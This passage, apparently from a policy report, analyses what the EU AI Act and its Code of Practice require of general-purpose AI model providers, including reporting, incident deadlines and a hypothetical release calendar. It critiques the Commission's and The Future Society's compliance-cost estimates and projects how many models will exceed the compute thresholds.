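- The model's capabilities, tendencies, and tools or other means of acting have not changed since the last report.
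- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the company identified.

A company must update the report earlier if it has reason to believe that its argument for release no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or because the model has gained important new abilities. If the company makes a change that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. This requirement could matter more than the six-month schedule for companies that improve their models every few weeks. A refined version still counts as the same model, so it doesn't automatically require a new report. A small fix to the model's tone would need no update, but a new ability to work alone for days probably would.

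Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason for doubt, the company must also assess whether the procedures in its Framework still suit the models it expects to have over the next year, and whether it has followed them. If it is at risk of breaking its own rules, it needs a plan to prevent that. It must give the AI Office any new version of the Framework or of a Model Report within five business days of approving it internally.

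In the meantime, the company must monitor how the model behaves in use. It can collect feedback, pay people who report flaws, or watch public forums for signs of misuse. CADE reported that at the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office explained how analyzing usage can reveal risks that tests before release missed. The company must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to its most capable versions, including versions with few safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings responsibly, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings.

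### Reporting serious incidents

When a model contributes directly or indirectly to serious harm, the company must report the harm to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
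| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

These deadlines are in calendar days and apply even if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model helped to cause the harm. The first report covers seven points, including what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must also include an analysis of the root cause. A cyberattack resolved ten weeks after the first report would require at least four reports: the first, updates after four and eight weeks, and the final one.

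Since November 2025, companies have had an official form for reporting serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the form's fields as matching the information that the Code requires. The form saves some drafting, but finding the incidents may be the larger task. Signatories must look through sources such as news and police reports, social media posts and research papers. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could need a permanent team to decide which reported harms involve the model, and how. Companies can combine similar incidents from the same reporting period in one report.

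### Responsibilities and records

The chapter also requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. A company can be confident that it complies if it gives oversight to a board committee and makes the executives who run research or products responsible for the risks they create. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, then monitors the process, and internal audit checks it. The chief risk officer can't also run research or product development.

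A large public company may already have most of these posts, but a young laboratory whose head of research also handles safety would have to hire or promote someone. It would then pay that salary every year, no matter how few models it released.

A signatory must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and of how products use the model, for at least ten years after release. It must keep incident records for at least five years. It must also keep track of its main decisions and why it chose particular methods, but this information can stay in separate emails, minutes and test logs, provided that staff can find and compile it if the AI Office asks.

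### What reduces the work

Several rules let a company avoid repeating work. It can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and refer to reports it has already sent instead of copying them. One Model Report can cover several models if understanding how the company manages the risks of one requires reading about the others.

The largest reduction comes from the "similarly safe or safer" route. It lets a company compare a new model with a "safe reference model", which must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. There must also be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

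- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on all relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The company must know the reference model well. It can use one of its own models, but it can use another developer's model only if it has all the information needed to assess that model fully, including its parameters. A competitor's chatbot doesn't qualify just because it seems more dangerous.

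The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so it can remove part of the work. Suppose a new model writes much better code than the last one but has no more biological knowledge. The company might need external evaluators for cyber offence but not for biological weapons. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company also doesn't have to make the six-monthly updates or publish a summary of its Model Report. It must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and file a report that justifies the comparison. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

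This route is most useful for a cheaper model that a company trains separately and sells alongside its flagship. It does little to ease the compliance burden for the flagship, since developers usually release a new flagship because it is more capable.

Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, can include less detail in their Model Reports. They can put one board member in charge of oversight instead of a committee, and they can ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. None of these concessions lowers the standards for evaluations or security. A start-up with 80 employees, for example, still has to find people who can test whether its model can help build weapons.

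### A release calendar

How much compliance work affects a release date depends heavily on when the company does it. In an imaginary example, a developer is building Heron, its first systemic-risk model. Pre-training takes 16 weeks, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable product, takes another 8. These durations are assumptions, not figures from the Code, and real training runs vary widely.

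The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run begins. Heron's developer finishes its estimate, 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, on the first day of the calendar. It then has two weeks to send the Commission a notification that includes the estimate and the method behind it. It sends the notification at the end of week 2 and starts pre-training. Even if the developer argues that Heron poses no systemic risk, its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

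Under the Code, the company must approve its Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. For Heron, the four-week deadline falls at the end of week 6. The company must then give the AI Office access to the Framework within five business days, by the end of week 7. Pre-training ends in week 18 and the model is ready in week 26, so the Framework doesn't hold up the release.

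The two-week deadline matters when a company discovers late that its model will exceed the threshold. Suppose Heron's developer had expected the model to stay below 10^25 FLOP, but extra post-training took it over, and the developer notified the Commission at the end of week 23. To still release Heron at the end of week 26, the developer would have to write and approve a Framework within one week, by the end of week 24. Otherwise, it would have to postpone the release. A company with a Framework from an earlier model would only need to update it.

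The rest of the calendar depends on the order of the steps. The table uses four weeks for each round of evaluations, in line with the example of 20 business days, and four weeks for a public call for external evaluators. The other durations are assumptions. The last two columns show the week in which the company finishes each step.

| Step | Time needed | One after another | Alongside training |
|---|---|---|---|
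| Search for external evaluators | 4 weeks | Week 30 | Week 8 |
| Identify risks and write scenarios | 2 weeks | Week 32 | Week 10 |
| Run the company's own evaluations | 4 weeks | Week 36 | Week 26 |
| Have external evaluators test the model | 4 weeks | Week 40 | Week 26 |
| Repeat key tests on the finished model | 1 week | Not needed | Week 27 |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable | 1 week | Week 41 | Week 28 |
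| Write the Model Report | 2 weeks | Week 43 | Week 28 |
| **Release** | | **Week 43** | **Week 28** |
| **Time added after the model is ready** | | **17 weeks** | **2 weeks** |

A company that starts compliance work only when the model is ready delays release by 17 weeks. Doing the work alongside training cuts the delay to two weeks, because the company finds its evaluators early, has both groups test a nearly finished version at the same time, and writes the report while the last checks are under way. This approach takes slightly more staff time because it includes one more week of testing.

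The short calendar works only if the results for the nearly finished version are still valid for the final one. If the last weeks of post-training change Heron so much that both groups must test the finished model for four weeks, testing ends in week 30 and the company decides in week 31, which brings the added time to five weeks. Delivering the Model Report late saves no time in either version of the parallel calendar, because the report is ready by the time the company decides. In the 17-week calendar, it could save up to two weeks, minus the time needed to write the interim report.

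These figures are total delays. The incremental delay is smaller for any company that would have taken some of the steps anyway.

After a release in week 28, the first six-monthly update would be due around week 54, unless an exception applied, and the first annual assessment of the Framework would be due around week 80. By then, the company might have started training a successor that required a new notification, new evaluations and another Model Report.

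Both calendars also assume that Heron passes. If the tests reveal an unacceptable risk, the company must improve the safeguards and assess the model again. Under the same assumptions, a full new round of parallel testing and a decision would take five weeks, plus the time to improve the safeguards. The new round could be shorter if the problem concerned only one risk and the other results still held.

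## What the Commission's own cost estimates cover

The European Commission has published two main sets of cost figures for the AI Act, one in April 2021, when it proposed the law, and one in November 2025, when it proposed amending it. Neither includes an estimate of what providers of general-purpose AI models spend to comply with the Act. People still quote the 2021 figures as the cost of the whole Act, probably because few other estimates exist.

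### The price of one high-risk system

Before it proposes a major law, the European Commission normally publishes an impact assessment, which compares the options and estimates their costs. For the AI Act, this was the *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021). *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Devenyi, Georgiev and de Pierrefeu, 2021), an outside study produced with researchers from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, supplied most of its cost figures. The study split each requirement into tasks, estimated the hours each task takes and multiplied the hours by a wage.

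The Commission used the same method in 2025 to estimate the cost of registering an AI system in an EU database. It assumed 2.5 hours of work at EUR 40 an hour, or EUR 100 per company.

The method suits routine paperwork better than frontier safety testing. In the earlier example, three testers spend 20 business days on each of four risks, or 240 person-days in total. At eight hours a day and EUR 40 an hour, their work would cost EUR 76,800. But EUR 40 is roughly the average hourly labour cost in Europe's information services, and someone who can test whether a model helps people build weapons probably costs several times as much. The estimate also leaves out computing time and outside laboratories, and the number of hours is itself an assumption.

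For high-risk systems, the Commission did have data on hours and wages. A table published with the Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* summarizes the results per system. The Board checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, and its opinion on this draft was negative. CEPS (2021) gives the study's figures for a quality management system, which is a company's written procedures for controlling how it designs, tests and corrects its products.

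| What the company pays for | Cost | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | EUR 6,000–7,000 | Once per high-risk system |
| Continuing to meet them | EUR 5,000–8,000 | Recurring, per high-risk system |
| Verifying compliance | EUR 3,000–7,500 | Once per system that needs it |
| Setting up a quality management system | EUR 193,000–330,000 | Once, if the company has none |
| Maintaining the quality management system | EUR 71,400 | Every year |

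A company's cost depends mostly on whether it already has a quality management system (the fourth row). If it does, it would pay EUR 9,000 to 14,500 up front to make one high-risk AI system compliant and verify it. A company starting from nothing would pay EUR 202,000 to 344,500 for the same product, more than 20 times as much. It would pay far less for its second product because it could reuse the same procedures.

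The Commission's cost estimates do not cover general-purpose AI models. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a report by ITIF, an American think tank critical of the Act, listed three categories in the draft law: prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk AI. The duties for general-purpose models entered the bill later, during negotiations between the European Parliament and the member states, and the Commission did not redo its assessment.

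The requirement for a quality management system also applies only to providers of high-risk systems. The Code's Safety and Security Framework is a similar company-wide document, but the 2021 work doesn't show whether it costs close to EUR 330,000, far less or far more. The Future Society, a non-profit, later reused some of the 2021 figures in its own estimate for model providers.

### How it became the price of the whole Act

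The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, published its cost report in July 2021. As quoted by CEPS, the report estimated that a small business could expect costs of "up to €400,000" for one high-risk product that requires a quality management system. That is close to €401,400, the top of the study's range for setting up such a system and maintaining it for one year.

CEPS replied in September that the Center had copied the numbers inaccurately and that a company pays the full cost only if it has no quality management system. The Commission had left the cost of such a system out of its impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff argued that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already have quality management procedures. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's report, defended including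 the cost.

Mueller counted the total cost of the system, the Commission counted only the incremental cost it thought companies would bear because of the Act, and CEPS gave the full cost and the condition under which a company would incur it. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) points out that the Commission excluded some cost categories that the CEPS study had counted. It advises readers to treat the study and the impact assessment as separate sources, which it says the Center failed to do. The Commission chose not to use the figure of EUR 330,000, so that figure is not the Commission's estimate.

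Critics of the Act also quoted a 17% overhead on AI spending. In the study, 17% was the cost of compliance as a share of the cost of developing a single high-risk system, for a developer with none of the required practices in place. Applying it to all AI spending assumes that every AI system is high-risk and that every developer has none of those practices.

The study's totals for the whole economy assumed that high-risk systems accounted for 10% of AI investment. This assumption alone reduces a 17% overhead on high-risk systems to 1.7% of all AI spending, even if no company had already been doing any of the required work. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications were high-risk, which would put the overhead at roughly 0.9% to 2.6% of all AI spending if spending were split in the same proportions.

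The study therefore supports its authors' reading rather than the claim of a 17% overhead on all AI. But the critics are right that the overall figure depends on how many systems are high-risk. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, pointed to the study's statement that the true share is unknown, and Mueller likewise said that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". If the share were 40%, the same calculation would give an overhead of 6.8% across all AI. Voss was also worried about start-ups. They are the companies most likely to need a quality management system from scratch, so the high figures could be about right for them.

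The dispute hardly matters for model providers, because changing the high-risk share from 10% to 40% does not help estimate how long it takes to write a Model Report.

### The savings counted in 2025

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, the regulation that has since amended the Act, mainly by postponing its high-risk rules. In the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), numbered SWD(2025) 836, officials estimated that the changes would save EUR 297.2 to 433.2 million a year. They added up five items:

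| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × EUR 1,000 | EUR 222.75 million |
| Postpone high-risk rules until standards or similar help exist | 34% of EUR 200–600 million | EUR 68–204 million |
| Simplify documents for companies slightly above the small-business limit | 1,250 companies × 25% of EUR 8,000 | EUR 2.5 million |
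| Stop registering systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 companies × EUR 100 | EUR 148,500 |
| Move supervision of some AI systems to the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × EUR 60,000 | EUR 3.7 million |

No line in the Commission's estimates covers the duties of general-purpose AI model providers. The last line comes closest, but it concerns AI systems built on such models, and its figure is for officials' pay. The Commission expects companies to save money too, because they would deal with one authority instead of 27, but it gives no amount.

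One proposed change did apply directly to model providers and would let them use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias in their models. The Commission also left this out of the total, because it had "no reliable evidence or estimate" for any measures beyond those in the table.

The figures also apply to the proposal before Parliament and the member states amended it, so they are not an estimate of the savings from the law adopted in July 2026.

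### How solid the savings are

The first row makes up between half and three quarters of the total, and it depends on the assumed average cost of EUR 1,000 per company. The Commission had asked companies in the AI Pact, a scheme for companies that promise to follow parts of the Act early, what the staff-training duty cost them. About 36% said up to EUR 10,000 a year, and about 17% said between EUR 10,000 and EUR 50,000. The Commission chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many companies would train their staff anyway. These are sensible reasons to go below EUR 10,000, but they don't justify EUR 1,000 in particular. At EUR 500 the saving would be EUR 111 million, and at EUR 2,000 it would be EUR 445 million, more than the top of the range for all five changes together.

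The 34% in the second row comes from the same survey, which asked how much more compliance with the high-risk rules would cost without harmonised standards. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50–80%, 26.67% expected 20–50%, and the others couldn't give a figure. The Commission doesn't explain how it averaged these answers, but the result is 34% if one uses 80% for the top group, the midpoint for each of the next two, and zero for those who gave no figure. Excluding the companies that gave no figure raises the average to about 57% and the saving to between EUR 113 million and EUR 340 million.

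Both numbers are based on answers from only a few companies. The survey ran for two weeks in September 2025 and received 44 responses, but the percentages for this question are only possible if 15 or 30 people answered it. The 34% is then multiplied by the 2021 estimate of the total cost of the high-risk rules to all companies, so any error in that estimate carries over to the result.

*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Berlin think tank Jacques Delors Centre, raises the more basic objection that the Commission counted the savings from the changes and ignored the costs. For example, ending the registration of exempt systems would save each company EUR 100 but make it harder for authorities and the public to see where companies use AI in sensitive areas. Enforcement might then cost more than the EUR 148,500 saved in total. Under the proposal, governments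 and the Commission would encourage companies to provide AI training instead of requiring it, and the Centre doubts that they could do so meaningfully without spending money. Some companies had already prepared for the original high-risk deadline and might have to adapt again. Under the Commission's own handbook for assessing laws, officials should compare savings with indirect costs and lost benefits.

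In its proposal, the Commission describes the amendments as technical changes that make agreed rules easier to apply, and argues that no alternative options could "meaningfully be tested and compared". It relied on the original impact assessment and several rounds of consultation. It also expected clearer rules to produce savings by reducing the need for legal advice and repeated work, but it could not quantify those savings. Most of the Act did not yet apply, so there was little experience to measure.

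The lack of experience justifies rough numbers, but it doesn't explain why the Commission estimated only the savings. Postponing the high-risk rules for a year or more also postpones whatever protection they give, and the Commission acknowledges this delay without putting a monetary value on it. The Centre is right on this point, and the totals are best read as gross savings under favourable assumptions. However, the Centre doesn't estimate net savings, so its criticism shows that the totals may be too high but not by how much.

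### What the AI Office costs

The Commission has been more specific about its own staff. In 2021, it expected the Act to need five full-time employees at EU level. In 2025, it asked for 53 for the AI Office's proposed new tasks alone: 50 for enforcement and three to run a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can test AI under supervision. It planned to move 15 of them from other work and hire 38. (The savings calculation uses 55 employees instead of 53.)

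These people would supervise at least 230 AI systems built on general-purpose models, up to 100 more inside large online platforms, and hundreds of smaller systems on those platforms. They would be in addition to the staff who already supervise the models themselves, so the 53 can't be used to estimate how closely the AI Office examines a Model Report or how many questions it sends a provider.

The budget in the proposal also casts doubt on the EUR 3.7 million saving. The Commission valued every official at EUR 60,000 a year, but it budgeted EUR 5.8 million for the 53 EU staff in 2027, or about EUR 109,000 each. If EU staff cost that much and national officials cost EUR 60,000, the saving falls to about EUR 1 million. The saving would be larger if national officials also cost more than EUR 60,000.

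### Why model providers are missing

The Commission wrote in the 2025 working document that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the existing Act costs businesses. By then, the duties for general-purpose models had applied for three and a half months, and the Commission had published its guidelines and the template for the training summary and had judged the Code of Practice adequate. Either that work had produced no estimate of providers' costs, or the Commission evidently did not think the estimate reliable enough to mention.

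Providers of general-purpose models are also missing from a list that the Commission drew up to help it look for unnecessary paperwork. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had promised the European Parliament a full list of the reporting duties that EU digital law places on companies. The list, an annex to the working document, covers the law as of 15 October 2025. From the AI Act, it includes duties of providers of high-risk systems and of companies that import, distribute or use AI systems. It omits the duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, the documentation that every model provider must supply on request, and the reporting of serious incidents involving systemic-risk models.

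The omission could matter because the Commission is using the list in its "Digital Fitness Check", a review of the combined effect of EU digital laws, and has asked companies for their views on it. The Jacques Delors Centre reports that the Commission plans to adopt the review in early 2027. A model provider can still bring up its own duties in the consultation but would have to supply its own figures. A full evaluation of the AI Act is not due until 2029.

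### Does signing the Code reduce the burden?

The Commission said that the Code reduces signatories' administrative burden, but it gave no figure, and its 2025 documents don't contain one. Its AI Omnibus proposal mentions the Code among the measures that make the rules clearer and easier to apply, but doesn't estimate a saving from it. The Code is also absent from the savings table, which covers only changes to the law.

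The AI Pact survey is the closest thing to evidence that the Code saves developers work. Many respondents expected compliance to cost much more without harmonised standards "or similar tools", and the Code is arguably a similar tool. But the question was about high-risk systems, and most respondents had probably never trained a frontier model. A harmonised standard also carries more legal weight than the Code. The survey makes it plausible that an agreed method saves work, but it doesn't show how much the Code saves a developer such as OpenAI or Google.

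Signing the Code also adds work. A signatory doesn't have to justify its own approach, but it promises to follow the Code's specific measures. For the chapters it signs, it gives up any cheaper way it might have had to meet the Act's short, general duties.

If explaining its own approach would take a company six person-months, and the Code requires four person-months of work that the company could otherwise avoid, signing saves two person-months. If the numbers are reversed, signing adds two person-months of work, though the company may still sign to lower its legal risk. Signing seems more likely to save work for a developer that already works much as the Code prescribes, and to add work for one that would have to build new procedures.

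## An independent estimate, and what happens when its assumptions change

The Commission has never published an estimate of what it costs model providers to comply, but The Future Society, a non-profit, did so in December 2023, as EU negotiators approached their last round of talks. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* put the cost at between 0.07% and 1.34% of what a company spends to build a large model, and called this "negligible".

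The group favoured binding rules, and it used the result to recommend stricter ones than the negotiators were then discussing. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft, because that was the most demanding version under consideration. The figures are therefore a forecast by a participant in the debate, and they apply to a draft that never became law. They are still useful because the group published its assumptions, so anyone can change them and recalculate the cost.

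Article 28b of the draft covered every "foundation model", including open-source ones. Providers would have had to reduce risks with the help of independent experts, check their data, log energy use, write technical documentation, set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. The Future Society counted only the work it thought companies were not already doing, which left evaluations, documentation and quality management.

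### Rebuilding the estimate

The Future Society estimated the cost of internal evaluations for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the Act's eventual threshold for systemic-risk models. It assumed that the company needs five people for three months, in addition to the safety testers it already employs. Three are operations and legal officers paid EUR 200,000 a year each. The other two are researchers who attack the model to find its weaknesses. They are each paid EUR 424,906 a year, the highest salary the group found in a job advertisement from Anthropic. Three months' pay for all five comes to about EUR 362,500.

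An external evaluation at this size takes a month. The provider pays for 10 days of experts' time at USD 3,000 a day and EUR 30,000 in other fees, and the equivalent of one and a half of its own staff help the evaluators. One round costs about EUR 92,000. The group expected one model in ten to fail and need a second round, which raises the average cost to EUR 101,162.

Documentation and quality management add EUR 360,000. Of this, EUR 330,000 is the top of the 2021 range for setting up a quality management system for high-risk products, and EUR 30,000 is for technical documents. The group reasoned that a general-purpose model is more complicated than a single high-risk product but that Article 28b required less detail. It assumed that these differences roughly cancel out, but gave no calculation.

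The three items total EUR 823,662. Building the model costs another EUR 60.7 million, so compliance is 1.34% of the combined cost of about EUR 61.5 million.

For larger models, each tenfold increase in training compute lengthens the internal evaluation by a third. The chance of failing the external evaluation also rises, reaching 90% at 10^26 FLOP, where each round takes three months instead of one. Documentation costs stay the same. The table gives compliance costs in thousands of euros, and the last row converts the internal evaluation into staff time.

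| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | 363 | 483 | 507 | 644 |
| External evaluation | 101 | 138 | 161 | 410 |
| Documentation and quality management | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Total compliance cost | 824 | 981 | 1,028 | 1,414 |
| Investment in the model | EUR 61 million | EUR 234 million | EUR 457 million | EUR 1,993 million |
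| Compliance as share of both | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.22% | 0.07% |
| Internal evaluation in person-months | 15 | 20 | 21 | 27 |

The largest model requires 33 times the investment of the smallest, but its compliance cost is only about 70% higher. The finding that compliance is a tiny share of investment for the largest model therefore depends on the assumption that testing a much more capable model takes only a little longer. The group had few data to check this assumption and described its arithmetic as "back-of-the-envelope".

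The person-months in the table leave out some staff. At 10^26 FLOP, employees who help the external evaluators add about 9 person-months, including the likely second round. The estimate gives no headcount for the EUR 360,000 of documentation, but at EUR 200,000 per person per year, that sum would pay for about 22 person-months. Adding both to the table's figure gives roughly 57 person-months, or slightly fewer than five people working for a year. Only about 11 of these, all in the internal evaluation, are research work, which is close to the 12 in the earlier example of testing for the four compulsory risks.

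The estimate is too high for most frontier developers because it counts the full EUR 330,000 for setting up a quality management system against every model, although a company sets up that system only once. Without that charge, complying with the rules for a developer's second model at 10^26 FLOP would cost about EUR 1.1 million plus the cost of maintaining the system, instead of EUR 1.4 million.

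### What the estimate leaves out

The Future Society presented its result as an "upper bound" on how onerous the Act's rules for these models could be. That no longer holds, because the final Act and the Code of Practice contain work that the calculation doesn't price:

- protecting the model from theft
- the copyright policy and the public summary of training content
- finding, investigating and reporting serious incidents
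- updating the Model Report and the Safety and Security Framework
- outside legal advice
- the computing time that evaluations use
- delay to the release

Security could be the most expensive item on the list for a developer that starts with weak protection, since it may have to rebuild the systems that store and run its models. Updates are easier to quantify. If a model stays among its developer's most capable for a little over a year and needs two six-monthly updates, each with half as much internal testing as the original assessment, the estimate at 10^26 FLOP rises from 27 person-months to about 53.

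The final law is also less demanding than Article 28b in places. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally needs no internal or external evaluations, and its provider doesn't need a quality management system. The 1.34% figure, the highest in the analysis, therefore applies to companies that the adopted Act exempts from most of the work included in that estimate. If such a company spent EUR 30,000 on technical documents, the share would be about 0.05%, not counting the cost of its copyright policy and training summary.

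### Changing the numbers

The following figures are illustrations. They keep the method of The Future Society and change one or two inputs at a time.

| What changes | Compliance cost | Investment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (10^26 FLOP) | EUR 1.4 million | EUR 1,993 million | 0.07% |
| Compliance costs ten times as much (10^26 FLOP) | EUR 14.1 million | EUR 1,993 million | 0.7% |
| Spending and pay closer to today's (10^27 FLOP) | EUR 4.9 million | EUR 10,000 million | 0.05% |
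| GPT-4, counting only the wear on the chips | EUR 1.0 million | EUR 79 million | 1.3% |
| The same, with compliance costs ten times as high | EUR 10.3 million | EUR 79 million | 11.5% |
| A small developer with the costs of a 10^24 FLOP model | EUR 0.8 million | EUR 10 million | 7.6% |

A tenfold error is plausible, judging by the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition rules for the largest online platforms. According to *The Digital Markets Act as an EU Digital Tax* (Barczentewicz, 2025), the Commission expected the DMA to cost all affected companies together about EUR 10 million a year. Amazon says its costs are "multiple orders of magnitude" higher than predicted. Meta reports close to 600,000 engineering hours, or about 3,750 person-months at 160 hours a month.

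Barczentewicz is a critic of the DMA, and the numbers come from the companies themselves. Some sound larger than they are. Meta also says that more than 11,000 employees worked on compliance, but 600,000 hours is only about 55 hours per employee. The DMA also made companies redesign products used by hundreds of millions of people, while the duties for AI models mostly concern tests, security and records. The size of the DMA error is therefore a poor guide to the AI Act, but it does give reason to doubt that an early estimate is accurate to within a factor of two or three. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, the share at 10^26 FLOP would rise only to 6.6%, assuming the developer invests EUR 2 billion.

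The table bases current spending on a forecast. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes a 2024 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that training a frontier model would soon cost about USD 1 billion and the next generation "more like $10 billion". The row assumes an investment of EUR 10 billion, a model of 10^27 FLOP, internal testing lengthened by another third, and pay and fees at three times their 2023 level. Internal testing takes about 36 person-months. Compliance costs more than three times as much as in the original 10^26 FLOP case, but it is a smaller share of the investment, which has grown faster.

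The choice of denominator matters even more. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, about 25,000 of them for GPT-4, although a developer can use the same chips for its next model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) describes a narrower measure, which counts the cost of the hardware only for the part of its useful life that the training run uses. Epoch AI's estimates, reproduced in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put GPT-4's training run at USD 41 million, or about EUR 38 million. Adding the EUR 41 million that The Future Society allowed for staff gives EUR 79 million, and the share for GPT-4 rises from 0.22% to 1.3%.

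The group defended its choice by arguing that capital is the bottleneck, since a company at the frontier often has to buy its chips before it can train anything. Its measure is a fair test of whether a company that can afford to enter the market can also afford to comply. But compliance costs recur with each model and chip purchases don't, so the narrower measure is better for estimating the burden per model. By that measure, the burden is no longer negligible if the costs are ten times the estimate, because compliance then takes more than a tenth of the budget.

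If a developer doubles its spending on chips, these percentages halve, but its staff still have the same amount of compliance work. Person-months are therefore a better measure of how many people the rules occupy.

### When waiting costs more than the work

Delay is missing from the estimate, and for a large developer it could easily exceed everything in it. A simple formula gives the order of magnitude:

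**cost of delay = weeks of delay × extra revenue per week from the new model × share of that revenue left after running costs**

The estimate should count only weeks of delay that the Act causes. It should also count only extra revenue from Europe, since the company can release the model elsewhere in the meantime.

A developer with annual revenue of EUR 10 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would earn about EUR 38 million a week there. That is a plausible size for one of the largest developers, since AI companies' combined annual revenues reached tens of billions of dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026). If a new model would raise the developer's EU revenue by 10%, and half of the increase is left after running costs, each week of delay costs about EUR 1.9 million.

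At that rate, a delay costs more than the EUR 1.4 million compliance bill for a 10^26 FLOP model after about five days. If compliance costs ten times as much, the delay would have to last a little over seven weeks to exceed it. In the earlier release calendar, a developer that tested during training added two weeks, which would cost this company EUR 3.8 million. The developer that left everything until the model was ready added 17 weeks, which would cost about EUR 33 million.

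The result is different for a start-up with EUR 20 million in revenue, all of it from the EU. With the same 10% and the same margin, a week of delay costs about EUR 19,000, so the delay would have to last 51 weeks to cost as much as the compliance work for a 10^25 FLOP model (EUR 981,000). But a start-up's new model may account for most of its business. If the model would double the start-up's revenue, a week of delay costs EUR 192,000 and the total matches the compliance cost after five weeks.

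The formula treats postponed sales as lost. The true loss is smaller if the model's successor is delayed too, because each model then stays on sale for as long as it otherwise would have. The loss is larger if customers sign a year's contract with a competitor during the wait. A developer with a small compliance team can therefore still complain about the burden in good faith, but the strength of its complaint depends on how many weeks the rules delay its releases.

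### How many developers face the full duties

A fixed cost is harder for a small company to bear, so the compliance burden also depends on which companies cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The drafters of the Code's Safety and Security chapter planned for 5 to 15 providers. The European think tank interface reports this as the number expected "at any given time". In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters base this range on the Act's definition of systemic risk, and they accept that the compute threshold may have been right when it covered only a handful of models.

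The count has already risen quickly. In December 2023, The Future Society knew of two private developers above the threshold, one of them unconfirmed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported crossing the threshold by July 2024, several more that outsiders estimated had crossed it, and perhaps a handful of others. Epoch AI has since identified 33 models above the threshold, plus 22 that are probably below it but might not be. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so the total for 2026 is at least 33.

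For a figure closer to the present, one has to use a forecast. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much computation the world would devote to AI, growing about fourfold a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release and divided that among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying inputs, which produced these medians and 90% ranges for the total released by the end of each year:

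| End of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When applied to 2020–2023, the method produced ranges that contained all the actual counts. A separate projection by Epoch AI is similar at the higher threshold, with around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

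These numbers are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. Kumar and Manning point out that some models never reach the EU market and that the law may not cover video generators, which would make the numbers too high. The numbers could also be too low because of gaps in the source database or companies that modify other developers' models.

One provider can have several models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. So in mid-2025 the number of developers was still within the drafters' range, even though the number of models was not. If developers kept averaging 2.75 models each, the median forecast would mean 28 developers by the end of 2026 and 60 by the end of 2028. That average could easily change, since the largest companies release models often and may account for most of the growth.

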